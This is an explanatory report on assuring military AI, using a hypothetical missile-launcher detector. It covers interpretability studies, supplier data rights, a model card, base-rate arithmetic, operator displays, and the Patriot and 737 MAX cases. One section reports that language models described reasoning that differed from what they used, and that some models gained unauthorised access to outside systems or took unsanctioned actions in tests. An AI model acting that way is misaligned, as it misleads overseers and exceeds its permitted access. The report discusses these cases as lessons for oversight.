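Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that the training data in effect become the specification. If engineers could state the right answer for every possible image, they could probably write the program without machine learning. Because they can't, the system learns from whatever the training images happen to contain, rather than from what the designers meant. If every launcher in the training set had its missile lowered, the detector has learned to find launchers with lowered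 missiles, whatever the requirements document specifies.

Repairs are difficult for the same reason. When a hand-written program misses a launcher under a camouflage net, an engineer can find the faulty rule and change it. The developers of a trained detector have to add pictures of launchers under nets and train it again, which can change its response to every other image. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of such a change except in the simplest models. The ministry therefore requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update.

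Testers also can't try every image the detector might receive. Even a tiny greyscale image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of those would be meaningless noise, but testing a sample of the rest doesn't guarantee correct answers on the others, because the detector's output can jump between images that look almost the same. It can be right about two similar pictures and wrong about a third that falls between them.

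Where a requirement cannot be traced to specific code, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate that the training method and data requirements together meet its intent. This is weaker than a direct trace, but it gives testers something to check, such as whether any training images show a raised missile. The ministry accepts that the remaining uncertainty will be too great in some applications, and that teams must not use AI there.

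### Tools for looking inside

Developers have tools meant to recover some of the lost explanation, but experts can misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied two that were popular at the time, generalised additive models (GAMs) and SHAP. A GAM makes a prediction by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so a user can plot every contribution. SHAP explains the predictions of more complex models by dividing the credit for each prediction among the features.

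The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work. They then watched eleven others examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Of these eleven, six used the GAM and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age.

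Four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Three noticed that education appeared twice, and three noticed that the bands for working hours were arbitrary. The participants did better on broader questions. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, and eight found possible improvements by looking at 20 wrong predictions.

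A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Across the research, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with tutorials. They also tended to favour deploying models they had found suspicious, even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants did this less. Eleven is a small group, and developers who had collected the data themselves would probably have caught more of the faults, but these were trained people using standard tools on a fairly simple model.

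Some of the difficulty lies in the explanations themselves. Suppose a simplified detector looks at only two features, a cylinder on the vehicle's bed and a long wheelbase. It gives a score of 0.1 to a vehicle with neither, 0.3 with only the cylinder, 0.2 with only the long wheelbase and 0.9 with both. To work out the cylinder's share of the 0.9, SHAP averages what the cylinder adds in each possible order:

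- **Cylinder first:** 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- **Cylinder second:** 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7
- **Cylinder's share:** (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.45

The wheelbase gets 0.35 by the same method, and the two shares add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A short lorry with a cylinder scores 0.3, because the two features matter mainly in combination. An engineer going by the cylinder's share of 0.45 might expect it to score 0.55.

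*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a check for this problem. The developer trains a GAM on the same data as the complex model. If the GAM is as accurate, SHAP's explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset; if it is less accurate, the developer should be wary of them. The gap in accuracy is extremely large for image and language tasks, so SHAP is unlikely to explain a launcher detector reliably.

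### What the makers of large models can confirm

Large language models, which an armed force might use to summarise intelligence, can explain their conclusions in plain English, but the explanation may be false. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, cite a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic that a model's description of its reasoning differed from the reasoning it had used. Even a fluent account of why a model reached a conclusion therefore needs checking against other evidence.

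Anthropic's safety work gives some idea of how much the developer of such a model can know. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument depends on claims about what the models can't do and what Anthropic would probably have noticed. Anthropic says it could be wrong if the models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

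METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

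The reviewers could confirm the conclusion but not much of the knowledge meant to support it. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had much more access to internal data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Redactions affected METR's related work on the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that they make that work harder for others to check.

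Developers can also be wrong about what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records, which found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. While assembling material for METR, staff found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. A search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs of an Anthropic model.

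These worries apply much less to the launcher detector, which can't plan or browse the internet. But preparing records for an outsider turned up something the developer's own search had missed, and that lesson still applies to the detector.

### Integrators

Müller and colleagues argue that policymakers often overlook integrators, partly because nobody notices them when they do the job well. The public summary of NATO's AI strategy, for example, discusses developing and using AI throughout but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. Müller and colleagues are writing about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but a vehicle detector also needs integrators to connect it to the drone, the map and the analyst's screen.

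Müller and colleagues use a case that involved no AI to show what can happen without integrators. In 2025, senior US officials discussed an upcoming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had saved a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The app's encryption worked, but Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have spotted the danger of using an ordinary phone that updated its own contacts.

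An integrator could do similar damage to the launcher detector without changing the network. If the drone compresses its images to save bandwidth, the detector may receive blurrier pictures than it did in testing. If the analyst's screen shows a score of 0.83 as "83%", the analyst will probably read it as the chance that the vehicle is a launcher. That reading is justified only if someone has checked the scores against real results in similar conditions. The integrator therefore has to know what the score means, how good the test images were, and how analysts read the display. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and mitigate any differences between the tested system and the final one.

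Knowing all this may not be enough because, as Müller and colleagues point out, the users of some systems are ministers or senior officers who can overrule an integrator or dismiss a contractor. These users may also bypass safeguards that are too awkward. The paper recommends mandatory induction training for integrators, regular discussions between them and users, and contracts that recognise the work as safety-critical. These recommendations draw on the researchers' own experience and a hypothetical case rather than a comparison of projects. They still seem sensible, because an integrator's knowledge of a problem is of little use if the integrator can't safely report it.

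In a hypothetical case, a government adopts an off-the-shelf language model. Müller and colleagues write that such models come with practically no documentation from their developers, so integrators must work out from scratch how the model behaves. That is too strong for the largest developers, since Anthropic's risk report alone is more than 80 pages long. But integrators can't learn from a general report on catastrophic risk whether the model summarises intercepted messages accurately, or whether next month's update will change how it summarises them.

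### When a supplier holds the knowledge

Suppose the army buys the launcher detector from a company that trained it on desert images, and then uses it in a wooded region. The army's testers can measure how much worse it performs there, but they can't find out which images were missing without access to the training data. If the army also has no right to modify the detector, it has to wait for the supplier to retrain it and pay what the supplier charges. If the supplier changes the software without telling the testers, their old results may no longer apply.

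A successful demonstration before purchase gives limited protection against later failure. The US military rates new technology on a nine-level scale, where level 7 means a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want reviewers to check that contracts cover performance and data rights, so that the military isn't left with a model it can't inspect or update.

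The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds, and says teams may need extra assurance capabilities to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. It requires a record of where all training and test data came from, including data from third parties. It recommends, but does not require, that contracts consider long-term access to data and algorithms and make clear who owns the data, models and tests. Teams should also check whether foreign export controls on data could stop them from modifying or even operating the system. An army has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so settling these questions after the first failure will probably cost more.

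The army doesn't need to own everything, because its testers can run their own secret set of images through the system without access to the model's weights. But they can't learn from those tests where the supplier bought its training images, or rule out that it has already trained on images similar to theirs. If the supplier won't release its records, an independent examiner could inspect them at the company's offices and report to the army. The supplier could protect real trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to veto publication of the findings, as Anthropic could with METR's October review.

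### What to hand over

Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the risk owner to be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk. That information should include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors, weaknesses and operational design domain. A *model card*, a short standard summary of a model, is a convenient way to pass it on. The ministry has its own template but has circulated it only internally. A card for the launcher detector that follows the published requirements might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

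| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.3. Results for earlier versions don't apply. |
| Purpose | Nominates vehicles in aerial images as possible missile launchers, for an analyst to check |
| Prohibited uses | Confirming a target; starting a strike without separate confirmation |
| Tested conditions | Dry, open country; daylight; colour camera; 20 to 40 cm of ground per pixel |
| Untested conditions | Woodland, rain, snow, night, camouflage nets |
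| Training data | 60,000 images, 3,000 of them showing launchers. Two exercise areas supplied 90% of the launcher images. No artificial images. |
| Design choice | Nominates at scores above 0.8. At 0.7 it would find 97% of launchers but wrongly flag 5% of other vehicles. |
| Test results | Flagged 380 of 400 launcher images (95%) and 200 of 10,000 images of other vehicles (2%). An independent team ran the tests. |
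| Correct nominations | About 84% where one vehicle in 10 is a launcher; about 32% where one in 100 is |
| Known errors | Flags pipe lorries and fuel tankers; misses launchers partly hidden by buildings |
| Outside tested conditions | Still nominates vehicles and gives no warning. Nobody has demonstrated safe behaviour. |
| Security | One commercial image source unchecked for tampering; no tests with deceptive paint |
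| Dependencies | Uncompressed images; the processor used in the tests. Retest if either changes. |
| Support | Supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes. Named engineer on call day and night. |

The card gives counts as well as percentages because 95% could mean only 19 images out of 20. If 400 images each showed a different launcher, the true rate in similar conditions would probably lie between about 92% and 97%. But the evidence is much weaker if they show only 16 different launchers, so a good tester would ask how many there were before accepting the card.

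Each entry should refer to a fuller record, such as the list of image sources or the individual test results, so that developers who inherit the system and anyone investigating an accident can consult it.

The entry on behaviour outside the tested conditions should stop the project for now, because the ministry requires a demonstration that the system behaves safely there and this team doesn't have one. The team could add a check that blocks nominations when an image shows snow or dense trees, and then test whether the check works. Without a working check, an analyst looking at a snowy field would see nominations that look just as reliable as those from the desert.

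## Operators and analysts: knowing when the system is likely to be wrong

When a detector flags many lorries in a snowy field, an analyst has to accept each detection, reject it or refer it to someone else. The detector's error rate on similar vehicles in similar conditions is the most useful information for this decision, much more useful than knowing how the network turns pixels into a score. In several experiments, people who could see how a system worked were worse at catching its mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers rather than analysts, but it is fairly consistent.

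### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise meaning to "knowing when the system is wrong". It describes a system's *error boundary*, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong, as a function *f* that is true for an input if the system's output is correct and false if it isn't. The operator's mental model is a second function, *m*, which is true for the inputs on which the operator trusts the system. The operator accepts a wrong answer when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects a correct one when *m* is false and *f* is true.

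Some error boundaries are much easier to learn than others. An analyst can easily learn that the detector is wrong about pipe lorries, but a pattern such as "wrong about pipe lorries in rain and fuel tankers at dusk" is harder to remember and much harder to work out from experience. Consistent errors are also easier to learn. If the detector mistakes every pipe lorry for a launcher, the analyst can check pipe lorries. If it mistakes most of them, and occasionally a bus, no simple rule covers all its errors. The network may also respond to a difference between two lorries that no analyst can see, so its failures look random even if they aren't. And the more features an analyst has to consider, such as length, load, colour and weather, the more possible patterns of error there are.

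Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game. In each version, 25 online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16, and overriding Marvin earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, because at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random and didn't intend workers to learn it, so to make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed.

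In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker realised that the colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

Workers earned less when describing Marvin's failures took two combinations of features instead of one, and generally less as the number of visible features grew. Inconsistency was hardest to cope with when Marvin was sometimes right within the group of objects it tended to fail on and sometimes wrong outside it. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in that group and never on any others, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85% of the group and 15% of the other objects, the share making the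 best choice stayed close to half.

A less accurate system can therefore be better to work with. Suppose one detector misidentifies 4% of vehicles, with no pattern that anyone can find. Another misidentifies 6%, but pipe lorries account for five of those six percentage points. An analyst who checks every pipe lorry carefully could cut the second detector's errors to about 1%, but could do little to reduce the first detector's errors.

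*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the players' AI helpers. One helper stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood a failure like this were better at choosing when to use the AI and could work around the failure, for instance by moving their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner.

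Marvin's coloured shapes are very different from aerial images, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to screen out people who weren't trying. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also points out that little other research compares different patterns of AI error. But the biggest difference from the analyst's job is that Marvin's users found out immediately whether each decision was right. A launcher analyst may wait weeks to find out, or never find out, and should not learn when the detector fails by approving mistaken strikes on pipe lorries.

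The developers therefore have to find the error boundary in testing and describe it to operators and analysts. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term *behaviour descriptions* for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. "Half the nominations in woodland are wrong" is an example. Such descriptions seem to help. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* reports an experiment by Talone in which people who had learned how different conditions affected a robot's performance relied on it more appropriately.

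The boundary also moves when developers update the system. Suppose version 1.3 of the detector is right about 900 of 1,000 test images and version 1.4 is right about 930, but version 1.4 is wrong about 45 of the images that version 1.3 got right. Analysts will go on trusting the detector in those 45 cases, where they no longer should. Bansal and colleagues measure this by the share of old successes that the new version keeps, which here is 855 out of 900, or 95%. In work that includes *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), they found that a more accurate update can make the team perform worse if it goes against what users have learned to expect. A release note for analysts should therefore list the new failures, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

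### Why most nominations can be wrong

Even if the detector performs exactly as it did in its tests, an analyst who forgets how rare launchers are can badly misjudge its nominations. In dry, open country it flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles. Far more than 2% of its nominations may be wrong, because the 2% is a share of all the other vehicles, which may greatly outnumber the launchers.

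For 10,000 vehicles, the calculation is:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one in 10) | 95% of 1,000 = 950 | 2% of 9,000 = 180 | 950 ÷ 1,130 = 84% |
| 100 (one in 100) | 95% of 100 = 95 | 2% of 9,900 = 198 | 95 ÷ 293 = 32% |
| 10 (one in 1,000) | 95% of 10 = 9.5 | 2% of 9,990 = 200 | 9.5 ÷ 209.5 = 5% |

Nobody will do this arithmetic at a busy screen, but there is a shortcut. The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag a launcher as it is to flag another vehicle (95 ÷ 2), which is close to 50. So the analyst can estimate how many ordinary vehicles there are for each launcher and divide by 50. The result is roughly the number of false nominations for each correct one. With 99 ordinary vehicles per launcher, the analyst should expect about two false nominations for each correct one, so about one in three will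 be right. The version to memorise is even simpler: **if fewer than about one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, most nominations are wrong.**

The share of vehicles that the detector flags also helps an analyst judge how many of those flags are likely to be false. The detector would flag about 2% of vehicles in an area with no launchers, about 3% if one in 100 vehicles were a launcher, and about 11% if one in ten were. If it flags 20 of 1,000 vehicles, all 20 may be false alarms.

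The detector is still useful despite its low precision. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a nomination is only a reason to look more closely, but the analyst has to check 293 vehicles instead of 10,000, and those 293 include 95 of the 100 launchers.

The shortcut works only where the test figures apply. If the detector flagged 10% of ordinary vehicles in woodland, the analyst would have to divide by about 10 instead of 50. Precision would then fall from 84% to about 51% where one vehicle in ten is a launcher. An oilfield with many pipe lorries could have the same effect, even in perfect weather.

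Somebody also has to estimate how common launchers are. That estimate may be poor, but a rough range can be enough. If intelligence staff can say only that between one vehicle in 20 and one in 200 is a launcher, precision could be anywhere from 71% down to 19%. The analyst doesn't need a narrower range, because even 71% is far too low for a strike without separate confirmation.

### What to put on the screen

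Briefings cover groups of cases, but the analyst also needs help with the vehicle on the screen. The best-known scheme for choosing what to show is the situation awareness–based agent transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots and other "agents", systems that act with some independence. The model has three levels:

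- **Level 1, what the system is doing:** its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the detector, this might be a box around a lorry with the word "launcher".
- **Level 2, why:** its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. The label "long cylinder on the bed" would belong here.
- **Level 3, what it expects and with what uncertainty:** the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the reasons for doubt. The detector makes no plans, so the nearest equivalent would be "about half of woodland nominations are correct; trees hide part of this vehicle".

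The levels follow an older account of how people keep track of a changing situation, by noticing things, understanding them and predicting what comes next. A good display should make people trust an unreliable system less, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that more transparency always produces more trust. They also suggest that Levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short, which would suit a hurried analyst. Nobody had tested this by 2017, according to Bhaskara's review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

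The most useful experiment in that review is Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended one of two plans for each mission. The agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Every participant used all three versions of the display:

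| What the display showed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight recommendations were good, so someone who accepted them all would have scored 63%. Participants made the right choice about 68% of the time with the plan alone, 80% with reasons and 86% with the fullest display. Showing the uncertainty hardly changed how they responded to good advice, but it made them much better at rejecting bad advice. The notes on uncertainty described specific ways the plan could fail, such as the uncertain effect of fog on speed. Neither workload nor response time went up. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one bad plan in five.

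Other experiments show that extra detail can undo the benefit. In one by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, people guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog, they accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also said when the information was reported, the improvement disappeared. Participants presumably had to work out whether an hour-old report of fog still counted. An analyst could have similar trouble interpreting a score of 0.83 with no explanation.

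In the review's five studies, giving reasons usually helped, while adding predictions or uncertainty helped less reliably. Self-reported workload didn't rise in any of the three studies that measured it. Response time didn't change in two of the three studies that recorded it. In the third, people took longer in one of two experiments.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's larger review of 17 studies, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), also cautiously favours transparency. Operators often made more accurate decisions with a more transparent display, and workload rose in only two studies. Results for response time were mixed. But twelve of the studies used people who weren't experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people.

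Licensed nuclear operators in experiments responded faster and reported less workload when displays showed the automation's activity beside each piece of equipment. Separate displays about an automated agent running the whole plant had no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer abnormal readings with them. The kinds of automation also differed, so layout may not explain all of the difference, but the results are a good reason to put a warning about snow on the nomination itself rather than on a second screen.

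A general instruction to be careful is a poor substitute for a specific warning. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a more transparent display improved accuracy, workload and decision time for participants managing uninhabited vehicles. When participants' trust seemed inappropriate, the researchers also told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve accuracy.

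### Explanations that hide mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula. The shorter version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot.

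People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so in one sense they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added an absurd amount, more than a million dollars, for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the formula do this corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

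The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but not in the one where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, some participants also got a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

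Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. Some people may also have anchored on the model's figure because they could predict it. The red message did what an error-boundary warning should do by flagging a case where the model was likely to fail. It didn't explain the model at all.

This result differs from that of Mercado's experiment, where giving reasons helped. The most likely explanation is that Mercado's agent gave reasons for a particular plan, which participants could check against messages from their commander, while the price formula was the same for every apartment and contained no hint that one of them was strange. The tasks differed in many other ways, so we can't be sure. Still, the comparison suggests testing anything on the analyst's screen by asking whether the analyst could use it to find out that a particular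 nomination is wrong.

The formula was very useful to the researchers themselves, who used it to design apartments that the model would get wrong. A heatmap is similarly more useful to a tester than to an officer.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a modern language model. The researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a roughly four-minute video on how to use the tool. The rest watched a roughly nine-minute video that also explained how the tool generated its suggestions. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

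People who had seen the longer video knew more about how the tool worked, but their letters contained more errors. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers had expected the opposite, and a pilot with eight people had indicated the same. The researchers suggest that people who felt they understood the tool may have trusted it too much.

This is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments. The sample was small, the finding about faulty suggestions came from an exploratory analysis, and most participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions whichever video they had seen. The letters were otherwise about equally good. Still, five extra minutes on how the tool worked didn't make participants better at catching its errors. If analysts have only an hour for training, they should probably spend most of it on examples of the detector's mistakes.

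Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and having people make their own judgement before they see the model's. An analyst could look at the plain image of a lorry before seeing the nomination. This would add time to every check, so it may suit a doubtful nomination near a village better than a routine count of traffic.

### The Patriot batteries

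In two well-known cases, operators learned too little about how their equipment could fail, and people died. Neither system used machine learning, but in both cases someone decided how much the operators would know.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

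The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew believed it was coming for them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the classification criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles found around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The ministry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire.

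Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With around 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt the system when it reported a lone missile in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

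The US Army and the Patriot's developers decided how deeply crews would understand the system. Their reasoning was defensible for the war they had in mind. The Defense Science Board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it, because there would be no time to question each track. Iraq in 2003 was different, and the board recommended more human oversight and control.

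John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the Patriot crews, wrote that earlier tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. This information hadn't reached the crews' training or procedures.

A crew trained on false alarms would have had a reason to use more of the minute it had to decide, though better training might not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had little access to the wider air picture because it was still waiting for some of its communications equipment.

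### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. In the original version, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

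The Lion Air pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 for permission to leave it out, arguing that pilots would encounter MCAS only well outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but the officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that Boeing was extending the function to lower speeds.

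Boeing also had a financial reason for wanting existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions. The sessions were expensive, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them.

In its safety case, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms of a false activation without knowing the cause. They would treat it like any other runaway of the tail's controls, for which they already had a procedure, and react within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

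The pilots needed more than the knowledge that MCAS existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS, but they switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing and the FAA had sent out warnings, used the same switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They later turned the electric control back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

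Pilots needed to know how the failure would appear so that they could recognise it and act. One bad sensor would set off several alarms at once, and the nose would go down again a few seconds after each correction. If the crew waited too long, they might be unable to recover by hand. An alert was supposed to warn them when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and put off the repair.

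Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often the system could act. It also required airlines to train their pilots in a simulator to handle an MCAS failure.

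## Commanders and approving officials: deciding where and how to use it

People above the Patriot crews and the 737 MAX pilots chose how little those crews and pilots learned about their equipment. They also decided when the equipment was ready and where it should operate. How much such officials and commanders need to know about a system depends on whether they are accepting it into service, setting limits for an operation or acting on a particular result.

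### Three decisions

The risk owner accepts the launcher detector into service once, perhaps months before anyone flies it, and has time to read the test reports and ask for more tests. A commander planning an operation may have an afternoon to decide whether it should search a certain valley and what confirmation its nominations will need. A commander who receives a nomination that an analyst has accepted may have ten minutes to decide whether to strike.

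Approval doesn't carry over from one decision to the next. Acceptance into service means that the detector has at least one acceptable use, but that may not include searching this valley. Even if the plan for the valley is sound, the vehicle now on the screen may not be a launcher.

| | Accepting the detector into service | Setting limits for an operation | Acting on one nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
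| Tested conditions | Which conditions did the tests cover, and what does the detector do outside them? | Does this area match them, and until when? | Did the drone take this image in those conditions? |
| Error rates | What share of launchers does it miss, and what share of other vehicles does it flag? | What share of nominations will be correct here? | Does this vehicle resemble a known lookalike? |
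| Age and origin of data | Where did the training images come from, and who keeps them current? | How old are the maps and the estimate of launcher numbers? | How old is the image, and what else supports the nomination? |
| Human check | How many false nominations did reviewers catch in trials? | Will reviewers here have the same time and training? | What did the reviewer look at besides the detector's image? |
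| Stopping | Who can withdraw the detector from service? | Who can suspend the search, and what should make them do so? | Who can call off the strike, and how late? |

Acceptance is also the time to ask whether the army needs AI for the job. For AI components with a risk rating of major or above, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that teams record why they chose AI over existing technology and get that reasoning agreed at the right level. If an armed force buys a civilian drone or robot that contains AI, the ministry requires the team to identify how military use differs from the use it was designed for, and to test how far performance drops. One difference is that an enemy may try to fool the system.

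For the valley, the commander's limits might be:

- Search only the open ground east of the river, in daylight, until the snow forecast for Thursday.
- Strike nothing on the detector's evidence alone.
- Suspend the search if the detector flags more than 6% of vehicles.

The 6% limit follows from the detector's error rates. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, as intelligence staff expect, the detector should flag about 3% of vehicles. If it flags 6%, either launchers are more than four times as common as they expected, or the detector is making more mistakes than it did in its tests. The commander needs to find out which before relying on another nomination. A named person on duty also needs the authority to suspend the search without asking permission when the limit is reached.

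Participants at a May 2024 meeting of the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes outside academics and engineers, thought that commanders in charge of deploying AI would need a deeper understanding than a basic training package provides, according to the minutes (MOD, 2024). The minutes don't specify what that understanding should include. The questions in the table are a reasonable start, and a commander can ask all of them without knowing how a neural network works.

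The participants also wanted suppliers to build in a "dial for human involvement" so that users could set limits themselves. A dial is useful only if the commander knows the trade-offs of each setting. For example, lowering the detector's trigger score from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the share of launchers it finds from 95% to 97%. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, the detector would find two more launchers but make about 300 more false nominations.

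Another suggestion at the meeting was that better explainability might have to compensate when a system enters service too quickly for full testing. For the launcher detector, explainability seems a poor substitute. The label "long cylinder on the bed" may help an analyst reject one lorry, but it doesn't show the risk owner how often the detector fails in woodland. The minutes also record the view that giving up robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable.

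### What the human check lets through

Commanders often hear that a person checks every nomination. They also need to know how many false nominations get past that person.

Suppose the detector makes 500 nominations, and reviewers catch 70% of the false ones but also wrongly reject 10% of the real launchers. With the detector's precision at 84% where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and 32% where one in 100 is, the results are very different:

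| | One vehicle in 10 is a launcher | One vehicle in 100 is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations | About 80 | About 338 |
| False nominations that reviewers catch | 56 | 237 |
| **False nominations that pass** | **24** | **101** |
| Real launchers that pass | 378 | 146 |
| Share of passed nominations that are false | 6% | 41% |
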